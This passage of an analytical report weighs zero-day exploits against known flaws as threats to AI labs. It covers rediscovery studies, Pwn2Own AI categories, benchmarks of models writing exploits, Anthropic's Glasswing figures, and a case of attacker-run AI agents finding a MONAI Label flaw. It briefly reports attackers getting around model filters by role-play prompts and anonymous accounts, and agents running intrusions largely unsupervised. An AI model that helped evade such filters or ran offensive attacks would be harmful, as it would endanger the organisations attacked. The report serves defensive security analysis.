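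### How long a zero-day lasts

A group that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY, whose researchers look for flaws and write exploits, gave them information on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders almost never see such data. More than half of the exploits were still secret on 1 March 2016, when the data ended.

These unfinished lifetimes make the average hard to calculate. An exploit that has been secret for five years might last another week or another decade. Leaving out such exploits would make the average too short, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which counts every exploit for as long as the data cover it. The simplest version assumes a constant risk of exposure and estimates the average life by dividing the total time all the exploits spent secret by the number that became public. If ten hypothetical exploits spent a combined 40 years secret and five became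 public, the estimated average life would be 40 ÷ 5, or eight years.

Ablon and Bogart estimated from 127 exploits that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years. The range must refer to the average, because individual exploits varied much more. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

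They found no type of flaw or software that reliably predicted a long or short life, but they had too little data to rule one out. They also found the categories "secret" and "public" too simple. Some flaws will never be patched because nobody maintains the product any more. In other cases, a programmer unknowingly removes the flaw while rewriting the code for an unrelated reason, but older versions remain vulnerable.

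The second possibility matters for AI software, which changes much faster than most of the programs attacked in 2002. Routine rewriting might break an exploit for an inference server within months. But operators who keep an old version because it works would stay vulnerable, and there would be no CVE to alert them. BUSBY's data ended years before today's inference servers existed, so 6.9 years is at best a rough guide to how long a zero-day in one of them would last.

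### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The owner of a secret exploit usually loses it when someone else finds the flaw and reports it. To measure how often this happens, Ablon and Bogart divided their data into intervals and calculated the share of BUSBY's flaws that others had found and disclosed by the end of each one. The median share was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.76% for one-year intervals. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, the share was 40%. BUSBY found many of its flaws late in those 14 years, so the 40% understates how many would become public if others had 14 years to find each one.

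Herr and colleagues used public records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 340 of them (12.7%) had two or more independent finders.

| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

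These figures are corrected from the first version of the paper, in which Herr and colleagues relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates even though ClusterFuzz or a single person had filed both. They later checked the records by hand and counted only cases with two different finders, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They still counted a flaw if both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found it, which seems fair because an attacker can also run a fuzzer.

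OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate probably reflects poor records more than a real difference. Two teams independently found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

Suppose that a government holds 50 zero-day exploits, and that the risk of losing each one in a year equals one of these rates.

| Rate used | Exploits lost in a year | Exploits left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart) | about 3 | 47 |
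| 10.8% (Chrome) | about 5 | 45 |
| 12.7% (all of Herr and colleagues' data) | about 6 | 44 |
| 21.9% (Android) | about 11 | 39 |

The government keeps most of its stock even at the highest rate. If its researchers work about as fast as BUSBY's, a small team could probably replace the losses. Waiting for others to find the flaws is therefore a poor way to disarm an attacker with a large stock.

The lowest rate, 5.76%, is probably too optimistic for the government. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% of exploits become public each year, or nearly seven out of 50. Some of the gap between the two rates may come from researchers who published their own flaws, which Ablon and Bogart would not count as rediscovery. Their yearly rates also varied a lot, so the median may be well below the mean.

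### Why the two studies disagree

The studies probably got different results mainly because they looked at different flaws. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often use the same tools on the same new releases, so they tend to find the same ones. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that would stay secret and may have avoided anything a common fuzzer would find.

The studies also measured different events. Herr and colleagues counted a match when two parties reported the same flaw, generally before the patch came out, while Ablon and Bogart counted one when a flaw in BUSBY's private collection became public. Their data would therefore not show whether a second government had found the same flaw and kept it secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a conference talk on the study, Ablon (2017) acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been better.

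More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A flaw that has survived in a private collection for five years is well past that period, and is probably harder to find than the average reported flaw. The rates from *Taking Stock* are therefore most relevant to newly found flaws, and applying them to the same stock year after year would be a mistake.

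One small piece of evidence comes from an actual government collection, the NSA hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2016 and 2017. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, which would make the rediscovery rate 20%. They warn against relying on this figure because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its flaws leaked.

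Whether finding and reporting flaws helps depends partly on how many there are. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate of rediscovery could mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that they are so common that two searchers rarely find the same one. If they are that common, an attacker can easily replace a flaw that gets patched, and reporting it does little good. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) offers some evidence to the contrary from Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox. It used the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws in these browsers are to find, and concluded that finding and patching them makes it harder for attackers to find more.

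### The 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025

Google counts zero-days that attackers have used, regardless of who found them. It tracked 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. A record 43 of the 90 were in enterprise products, including 21 in security and networking products such as firewalls and remote-access appliances. AI labs use many of the same products, so an attacker could use these flaws to break into a lab even if its AI software had no flaws.

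The Record gives a breakdown of the 42 zero-days that Google could attribute to a type of attacker.

| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 |
| Not attributed | 48 |

That year, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups. The vendors mostly attacked phones and browsers, while just over half of the state groups' zero-days were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. A lab's infrastructure team probably has more to fear from the state groups, though a surveillance vendor's customer could attack an employee's phone.

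The true number of exploited zero-days is almost certainly higher than 90. A case enters the count only if someone notices the attack, traces it to a particular flaw, establishes that no patch existed at the time, and makes the result public. Routers and security appliances often can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an attack, so Charrier and colleagues think the 14 zero-days they found in edge devices understate the real number. They also think attackers have become better at hiding attacks on browsers, which may explain part of the fall in browser zero-days. Better browser security may explain the rest.

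The count probably misses a larger share of spies' zero-days than of criminals'. Google's analysts began tracking the Oracle campaign when the criminals e-mailed executives to demand money, and a spy has no reason to send such an e-mail.

### Zero-days in AI software at Pwn2Own

At the Pwn2Own hacking contest, researchers reveal flaws that might otherwise have stayed secret. They attack fully patched products on stage, and the organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, passes the flaws to the vendors. The vendors then have 90 days to release patches before the Initiative publishes the details.

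Pwn2Own Berlin introduced a category for AI infrastructure in 2025. According to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin Zero Days nicht nur für KI*, it covered the databases Chroma, Redis and Postgres pgvector, the model runner Ollama, and NVIDIA's Triton server and Container Toolkit. That article counts 12 attempts, but the daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) list only ten, eight of which succeeded. Four of the successful attempts used new flaws, one each in Chroma, Redis, Triton and the Container Toolkit. The other four used flaws in Triton that NVIDIA already knew about but had not patched.

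In 2026 the organiser split the category into AI databases, coding agents, local inference and NVIDIA products. The daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) list 27 entries across these four categories.

| Product in 2026 | Entries | Succeeded with new flaws only | Succeeded with at least one known flaw | Failed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, a coding agent | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
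| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge, which converts models between formats | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| LiteLLM, a gateway | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LM Studio, which runs models on a user's own computer | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor, a code editor with AI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chroma | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
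| Ollama | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

The table shows that outside teams could find and exploit new flaws in a range of up-to-date AI products, usually with the help of AI agents. Contestants prepare their exploits in advance and presumably enter only when they have one that works, which would help explain the success rate of 23 out of 27. The number of entries also depends on which products the organiser chooses and how much it pays. The table therefore can't show that Codex is less secure than Claude Code, for example.

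The prizes were fairly modest. The 23 successful entries earned about $496,000, an average of $21,600 each, and the largest prize was $50,000 for an attack on the Container Toolkit. By comparison, an attack on Microsoft's Exchange server won $200,000. Prizes aren't market prices, since contestants also gain publicity and a second successful attack on the same product pays less. But a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily match these sums.

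Trend Micro concludes that every AI product that was hacked had this happen because it trusted input from an outside tool or protocol without checking it. This explanation fits many of the cases but not all. One of the attacks on the Container Toolkit used a memory error, and the attack on Chroma combined an integer overflow with a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of operations. Trend Micro's staff also acknowledge that they could not attend all the sessions where contestants explained the flaws they had used.

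The contest also suggests that different people often find the same flaws in AI software. In 2026, 9 of the 23 successful entries (39%) used at least one flaw that the vendor, an earlier contestant or the public already knew about. That is well above Ablon and Bogart's one-year rate and all of Herr and colleagues' rates. But many teams were examining the same few products at the same time with a deadline, so more overlap would be expected. Young software may also contain more flaws that are easy to find. Herr and colleagues mention a simulation in which the rediscovery rate was 9% for immature software and less than 1% for mature software.

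If so, a secret flaw in an AI product may not stay secret as long as BUSBY's did, but its finder is also less likely to be the only one who knows about it. During the 2025 contest, at least four outside teams had working exploits for Triton flaws that NVIDIA had not yet patched, so an operator who had installed every update would still have been vulnerable.

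## How AI models change the discovery and exploitation of flaws

AI models can help attackers find unknown flaws, which gives them more zero-days. Models can also turn a description of a known flaw into a working exploit, and the faster they do this, the less time operators have to install a patch. Models became useful for writing exploits before they became useful for finding new flaws.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

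Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, ran an early test on real software. They gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 a browser, a terminal and the CVE descriptions of 15 published flaws, mostly in web applications. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts. Without the descriptions, it correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

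Each attempt cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, so each successful exploit cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues guessed that an expert's time would cost $25. The sample was small. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found other people's instructions for exploiting some of the flaws.

Few of those flaws required the agent to work out what was happening in a program's memory, which is usually the hard part of exploiting native code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test built from 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

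For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a short description and an input that triggers the fault, but not the patch. It then has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove success, it must submit a secret value that only such code could read. Another AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

The main test switched off standard defences such as address randomisation. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

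| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Of these, exploited again with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

Even the best model failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks, but this is only weak reassurance. Each agent had one attempt per flaw, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it was still producing new exploits near the end. The scores date from May 2026, and newer models probably do better.

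The difference between the top two models is less certain than it appears in the table. Mythos Preview had extra instructions, Anthropic helped run its tests, and only a Claude model judged the results. In a comparison with human judges, Claude wrongly accepted two of 58 exploits.

GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per working exploit, counting failures. It exploited 22 of the kernel flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one. The kernel results are especially relevant to AI labs because an intruder with a restricted account on a Linux GPU server can use such an exploit to become root.

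Real attackers often have the patch too, which makes it easier to develop an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how fast Anthropic's models could exploit flaws that vendors had already patched. Mythos Preview produced exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*. The first took 31 minutes, and each cost less than $2,000 in computing. Developing such exploits used to take weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

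The 86% success rate is far above Mythos Preview's 17% in ExploitGym. Access to the patches and the choice of flaws may each explain some of the difference. ExploitGym includes many flaws that a fuzzer found, which may be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic was testing its own model, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Many operators use such ratings to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft presumably bases these ratings on a human attacker with limited time, so they may be a poor guide to what attackers will do when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and requires no human attention.

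### Finding unknown flaws

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

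Google's Big Sleep agent searches for flaws, and its CodeMender tool uses Gemini models to fix them. In 2024, Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* calls the two tools proof that AI can help defenders, but gives no figures for either.

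ExploitGym also provided some evidence about discovery, although it was not designed to. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret value through a flaw other than the assigned one 90 times, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. In a few cases it rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Some of these flaws may already have been public, since the benchmark uses old software versions.

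Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, has produced much more detailed figures. The project gives selected companies and open-source organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

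Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. Its public dashboard showed the following running totals on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Nobody yet |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six security firms engaged by Anthropic |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
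| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms for 1,862; no independent check for 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers replied, but may not have agreed |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for all 37,966 because the firms first reviewed those that seemed most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

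Maintainers can be much harder to convince. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 reports about curl, a popular tool for transferring data. Curl's developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. Some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs, and curl is probably a harder test than most projects because researchers have been searching its code for decades. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

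VulnCheck is scathing about Glasswing as a whole, and says that only 217 of the 37,966 findings have led to a fix. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats the figure of 217. That figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, where most details appear only after a waiting period, so it presumably lags behind the 629 on the dashboard. Comparing it with 37,966 is also unfair to maintainers and to Anthropic's models, because nobody had reported most of those findings to a maintainer. About 12% of the reported flaws have a patch.

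VulnCheck also points out that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, so the increase mostly shows that the earlier totals counted some flaws twice. VulnCheck instead takes it as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

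Other evidence supports VulnCheck's worry about delay. VulnCheck found several flaws in the ledger whose patches seem to predate Anthropic's reports, and the security company AISLE had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. People who use similar models may well find the same flaws, in which case the rediscovery rates that researchers measured in 2017 are probably too low for today's software.

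Outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without those fixes appearing in Anthropic's totals. Glasswing's full effect on security could therefore be much larger than that of the 629 patches counted, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Attacks in which AI helped to find a zero-day

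Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing servers through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. It didn't run code, and it worked only if the attacker already had a valid user name and password. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

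Google has high confidence that the criminals used a model, though it doesn't think they used Gemini. The exploit had tutorial-style comments, a tidy textbook layout and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

The type of flaw is some further evidence that a model found it. A developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the purpose of the check. Fuzzers tend to miss mistakes like this, but a language model can read the code and notice that it doesn't do what the developer seems to have intended. Missing or faulty access checks are common in AI software, so this ability could be particularly useful against it.

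Criminals have a reason to use a zero-day quickly. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, explains in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that they have to contact their victims to extort money, which makes it hard to keep the flaw secret for long. Spies do not have this problem. Google saw one North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them, which probably gave it more exploits than it could have managed by hand.

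The attack on MONAI Label is a clearer case of AI agents finding a zero-day. MONAI Label is an open-source server that researchers use to label medical scans and train models on them. In September 2026, an attacker used AI agents to attack universities in East Asia. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the attacker chose the targets and the goal of being able to run commands on them, and mostly left the methods to the agents.

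The agents failed for most of the first day, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). They spent about 16 hours attacking a database server at one university. They also collected about 80 real user names from staff directories and research papers, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords over six hours without success.

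The agents then found a path traversal flaw in MONAI Label's upload feature, which did not check where a user's file name led. It took them about 11 minutes to go from exploring the program's interface to writing files wherever the server's account allowed. In a later session, they used the flaw to plant code that ran when the server started a training job, which gave them root access.

Amazon's threat intelligence team discovered all this because the attacker had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. The panel was part of Cairn, an open-source framework for running AI agents as automated security testers. Amazon had the attacker's prompts and the agents' output, so its account of who did what is much stronger than Google's inference from the style of a script. Amazon called the flaw a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or public mention, as quoted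 in IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*. Somebody else may still have known about the flaw and kept quiet.

Amazon has only moderate confidence in the link to China, which is based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. It has not connected the attack to a government. It believes, but has not confirmed, that the attacker broke into a second university network through the same flaw.

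The 11-minute figure excludes the day of failures and the later work to gain root. The flaw was also an easy one in a program that requires no login by default, so a skilled person could probably have found it quickly too. But the vulnerable version had been public since 2024, and apparently nobody had looked closely enough to report the flaw. AI agents make it easy to examine obscure programs closely, which increases the risk to the many small AI tools that have had little attention from security researchers.

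The maintainers merged a fix into the public code on 19 October and published an advisory on 18 November. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that a fixed version, 0.8.6, came out on 22 November. Operators who used only official releases had no fixed version to install for 34 days after the fix became public, though they could have turned on the login or put the server behind a firewall.

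Other attackers also use Cairn. Gambit Security found that one criminal had used it, along with two similar tools, in a campaign that broke into at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 payment card records. UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says that Palo Alto Networks counted 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations and at least 10 successful break-ins. These reports show that agents can carry out real attacks, but they don't mention agents finding new flaws, and agents can do a lot of damage with stolen passwords and old flaws alone.

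### Will AI help defenders more than attackers?

The optimistic argument is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and a maintainer has to fix each one only once. If AI can find nearly all of them, attackers will eventually have little left to exploit, however good their own models are. This holds only if defenders have capable models before attackers do, maintainers fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them, and operators install the fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws.

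Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first and did not release it to the public. Attackers who want a model that no company can monitor or switch off have to use an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. The only open-weight model in ExploitGym, GLM-5.1, exploited four flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. The gap was large in May 2026, but a single set of scores isn't enough to estimate how many months behind open-weight models are.

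The gap was much smaller for ordinary commercial models. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws, partly because it often gave up early. The defenders' lead therefore came from access to one or two exceptional models, and most defenders lacked that access too. The maintainers of a small AI tool are less likely to be Glasswing partners than the makers of an operating system.

Attackers can also use commercial models. Google found that they get anonymous access to the best paid versions through intermediaries and automatically created accounts. AI companies respond with filters, and in ExploitGym OpenAI's filters stopped every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit. But the researchers used their normal prompts and did not try to get around the filters. Real attackers do try, including one group tracked by Google that told Gemini to act as a security expert auditing routers.

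Filters and account bans probably at least make attacks slower and more expensive. This may matter most for hard targets, which need the strongest models and many attempts. It would have mattered less for MONAI Label, where the flaw was simple enough that the attacker may not have needed an exceptional model.

Maintainers of the open-source projects in Anthropic's figures have so far not kept up with reports of flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported rose from 1,596 to 5,087, while the number patched rose from 97 to 629. That is more than six new reports for every new patch. The share of reports with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled to nearly 4,500.

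Anthropic is only one source of reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* says that the OpenSSL team used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many researchers were using the same tools to report the same flaws. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving many poor AI-generated ones. The quality of reports has since improved, but good reports take more work to handle.

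Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. This protects maintainers, but it also delays reports of real flaws. The security firms have confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic has reported through them. Some of these are duplicates or will never be fixed, but anyone who stole the list would probably have far more zero-days than the 50 in RAND's example.

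Attackers sometimes use a flaw during this waiting period, although it is often unclear how they know about it. Moses, Amazon's security chief, describes an attempt to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell four days before it was made public, when those who knew about it were supposed to keep it secret. The attacker may have learned of it from a leak or found it independently.

Optimists reply that AI can write patches too, as it did in DARPA's contest. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in Java libraries through their joint programme, Lightwell. They adapt each fix to the older versions that companies still run, so customers don't have to upgrade first. At least four other industry groups set out to help with the backlog in mid-2026, and the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate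 reports and patches.

This help is promising but hard to assess, because IBM and Red Hat have not said which libraries they fixed, how serious the flaws were or how long the work took. People outside the programme have to wait for the public fixes. Once a patch is written, someone who knows the program still has to check that it is correct and doesn't break anything. AI can reduce this work, but maintainers will be reluctant to let a model decide what goes into OpenSSL.

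The argument is probably weakest in assuming that operators will install the fixes in time. A project that finds thousands of flaws for defenders also gives attackers thousands of patches to study. Most such patches were not worth the effort when writing an exploit took an expert weeks, but many more are worth it now that an exploit takes a few hours and costs less than $2,000.

Meanwhile, operators are not installing patches within hours, as the slow uptake of Hugging Face's fix for Transformers showed. The number of patches is also growing. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined a spike in the flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations, including NVIDIA and the Linux project, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it. A lab that uses all of this software therefore has more patches to install and less time to install them.

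The best evidence on the other side comes from VulnCheck, despite its low opinion of Glasswing. It has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's discoveries and knows of attacks on only two of them. If attackers were routinely using AI to turn every new patch into an exploit, more of these flaws should have been attacked. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws aren't much use to attackers. That may be right, but attacks often take months to become known, and only a small fraction of all CVEs ever have a known attack, so the figure can't yet show whether the patches arrived in time.

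AI discovery of flaws will probably make well-maintained software safer and neglected software more dangerous, at least for the next few years. A browser updates itself on most computers within days, so it helps a lot when defenders find its flaws before attackers do. An inference server that someone installed for an experiment and forgot about doesn't benefit from a patch, because nobody applies it, and more attackers are able to exploit the flaw.

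Frontier AI labs should handle these flaws better than most operators. They have the strongest models before anyone else, so they can search the open-source programs they depend on for flaws and fix their own copies without waiting for a release. They can also use the models to test patches faster. But this only works for software that a lab knows it is running. An attacker's agents can also spend 16 hours on one server and then work just as persistently on the next.

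## Whether known flaws or zero-days are the greater danger to an AI lab

A security team that spends a week installing patches can't spend the same week preparing for flaws that have no patch. The argument for patching first is simple:

1. Most intrusions that begin with a software flaw begin with a known one.
2. AI labs face much the same attackers as other companies.
3. A lab can install patches before those attackers exploit the flaws.
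4. So a lab should put patching ahead of preparing for zero-days.

This is probably good advice for an ordinary software company and for most machines at a frontier lab. It is much less convincing for the machines that hold the model weights, especially if the lab already patches well.

### What the breach statistics count

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report pools records from many organisations. The latest edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026) and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries (Security Point Break, *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR*, 2026). Verizon reported that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026), up from 20% in the previous edition (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*).

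*M-Trends 2026* draws only on Mandiant's own investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. It reports that attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the investigations that identified the entry method.

Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32% both combine zero-days with known flaws, so they don't show which is more common. About two-thirds of intrusions began in some other way, such as with a stolen password or voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone). SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for only 6% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated, while voice phishing accounted for 23%. A lab that rents most of its computers from a cloud provider may therefore face more risk from voice phishing than from either kind of flaw.

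Analyses of exploited flaws separate zero-days from known flaws, but they count flaws rather than intrusions. VulnCheck's catalogue lists 884 flaws that were newly exploited in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them by the day the CVE record appeared, compared with 23% of those newly exploited in the first half of 2026. So roughly three-quarters of newly exploited flaws were public before the first known attack, though a public flaw doesn't always have a patch.

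Counting exploited flaws can give a very different answer from counting intrusions. Suppose attackers use one zero-day against five companies and one known flaw against 495. Zero-days then account for half of the exploited flaws but only 1% of the intrusions.

Criminals also sometimes use a single zero-day against many companies at once. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days when attackers began using them. They were in SAP's NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft's SharePoint, which many large companies use to run their business or store documents. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that most intrusions use known flaws.

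However, many of the attackers who used these flaws began only after the patch. Google's analysts saw at least four groups exploit the SAP flaw before SAP released its patch in April 2025, and six more afterwards. With the SharePoint groups included, the totals are at least six groups before the patches and nine after. A group may have one victim or hundreds, so we can't use these totals to work out what share of intrusions came after the patches. But prompt patching could have stopped some attacks on flaws that everyone classes as zero-days.

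The share of attacks attributed to zero-days also depends on which flaws are counted. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. But that percentage is based on a small number of flaws and excludes the older ones ransomware groups used. Talos, the threat research team at the networking company Cisco, ranked flaws of all ages by how often attackers targeted them in 2025. React2Shell, a new flaw in web software, came first, followed by one from 2017 and one from 2021. Many of those attacks presumably failed, so the ranking doesn't count intrusions.

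Known flaws probably account for most intrusions that begin with the exploitation of a flaw, since so many attackers scan the internet for old ones. But none of these figures shows this directly.

### The attacks that nobody detects

All of the figures leave out undetected attacks, a disproportionate number of which probably used zero-days. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, which excludes intrusions through flaws that are still secret. The 32% also excludes intrusions if investigators can't work out how they began.

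Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence of how such an intruder got in is gone by the time they discover the intrusion.

Espionage groups, which try hardest to stay hidden, made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

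Suppose 70 intrusions begin with a known flaw and 30 with a zero-day. If investigators trace 80% of the intrusions through known flaws but only 20% of those through zero-days, they will count 56 and six. Zero-days will then seem to account for about 10% of the intrusions instead of 30%.

Nobody knows the real detection rates. Many intrusions through old flaws also go uncounted, because a small company is unlikely to hire Mandiant to find out how a cryptocurrency miner got onto its server. But most of those are not the intrusions a frontier lab worries about most.

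### RAND's scores for different attackers

A frontier lab faces the same criminals as other companies, as well as attackers who specifically want its models. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND estimated how likely five types of attacker are to succeed with each kind of attack. The two strongest types are mostly states. A standard operation by a leading state group might have about 100 specialists for a year and a budget of up to $10 million, while a top-priority one might have 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion.

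| Kind of flaw | Amateurs | Professional opportunists | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported but not fully patched | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The score combines the chances that the target has such a flaw, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to.

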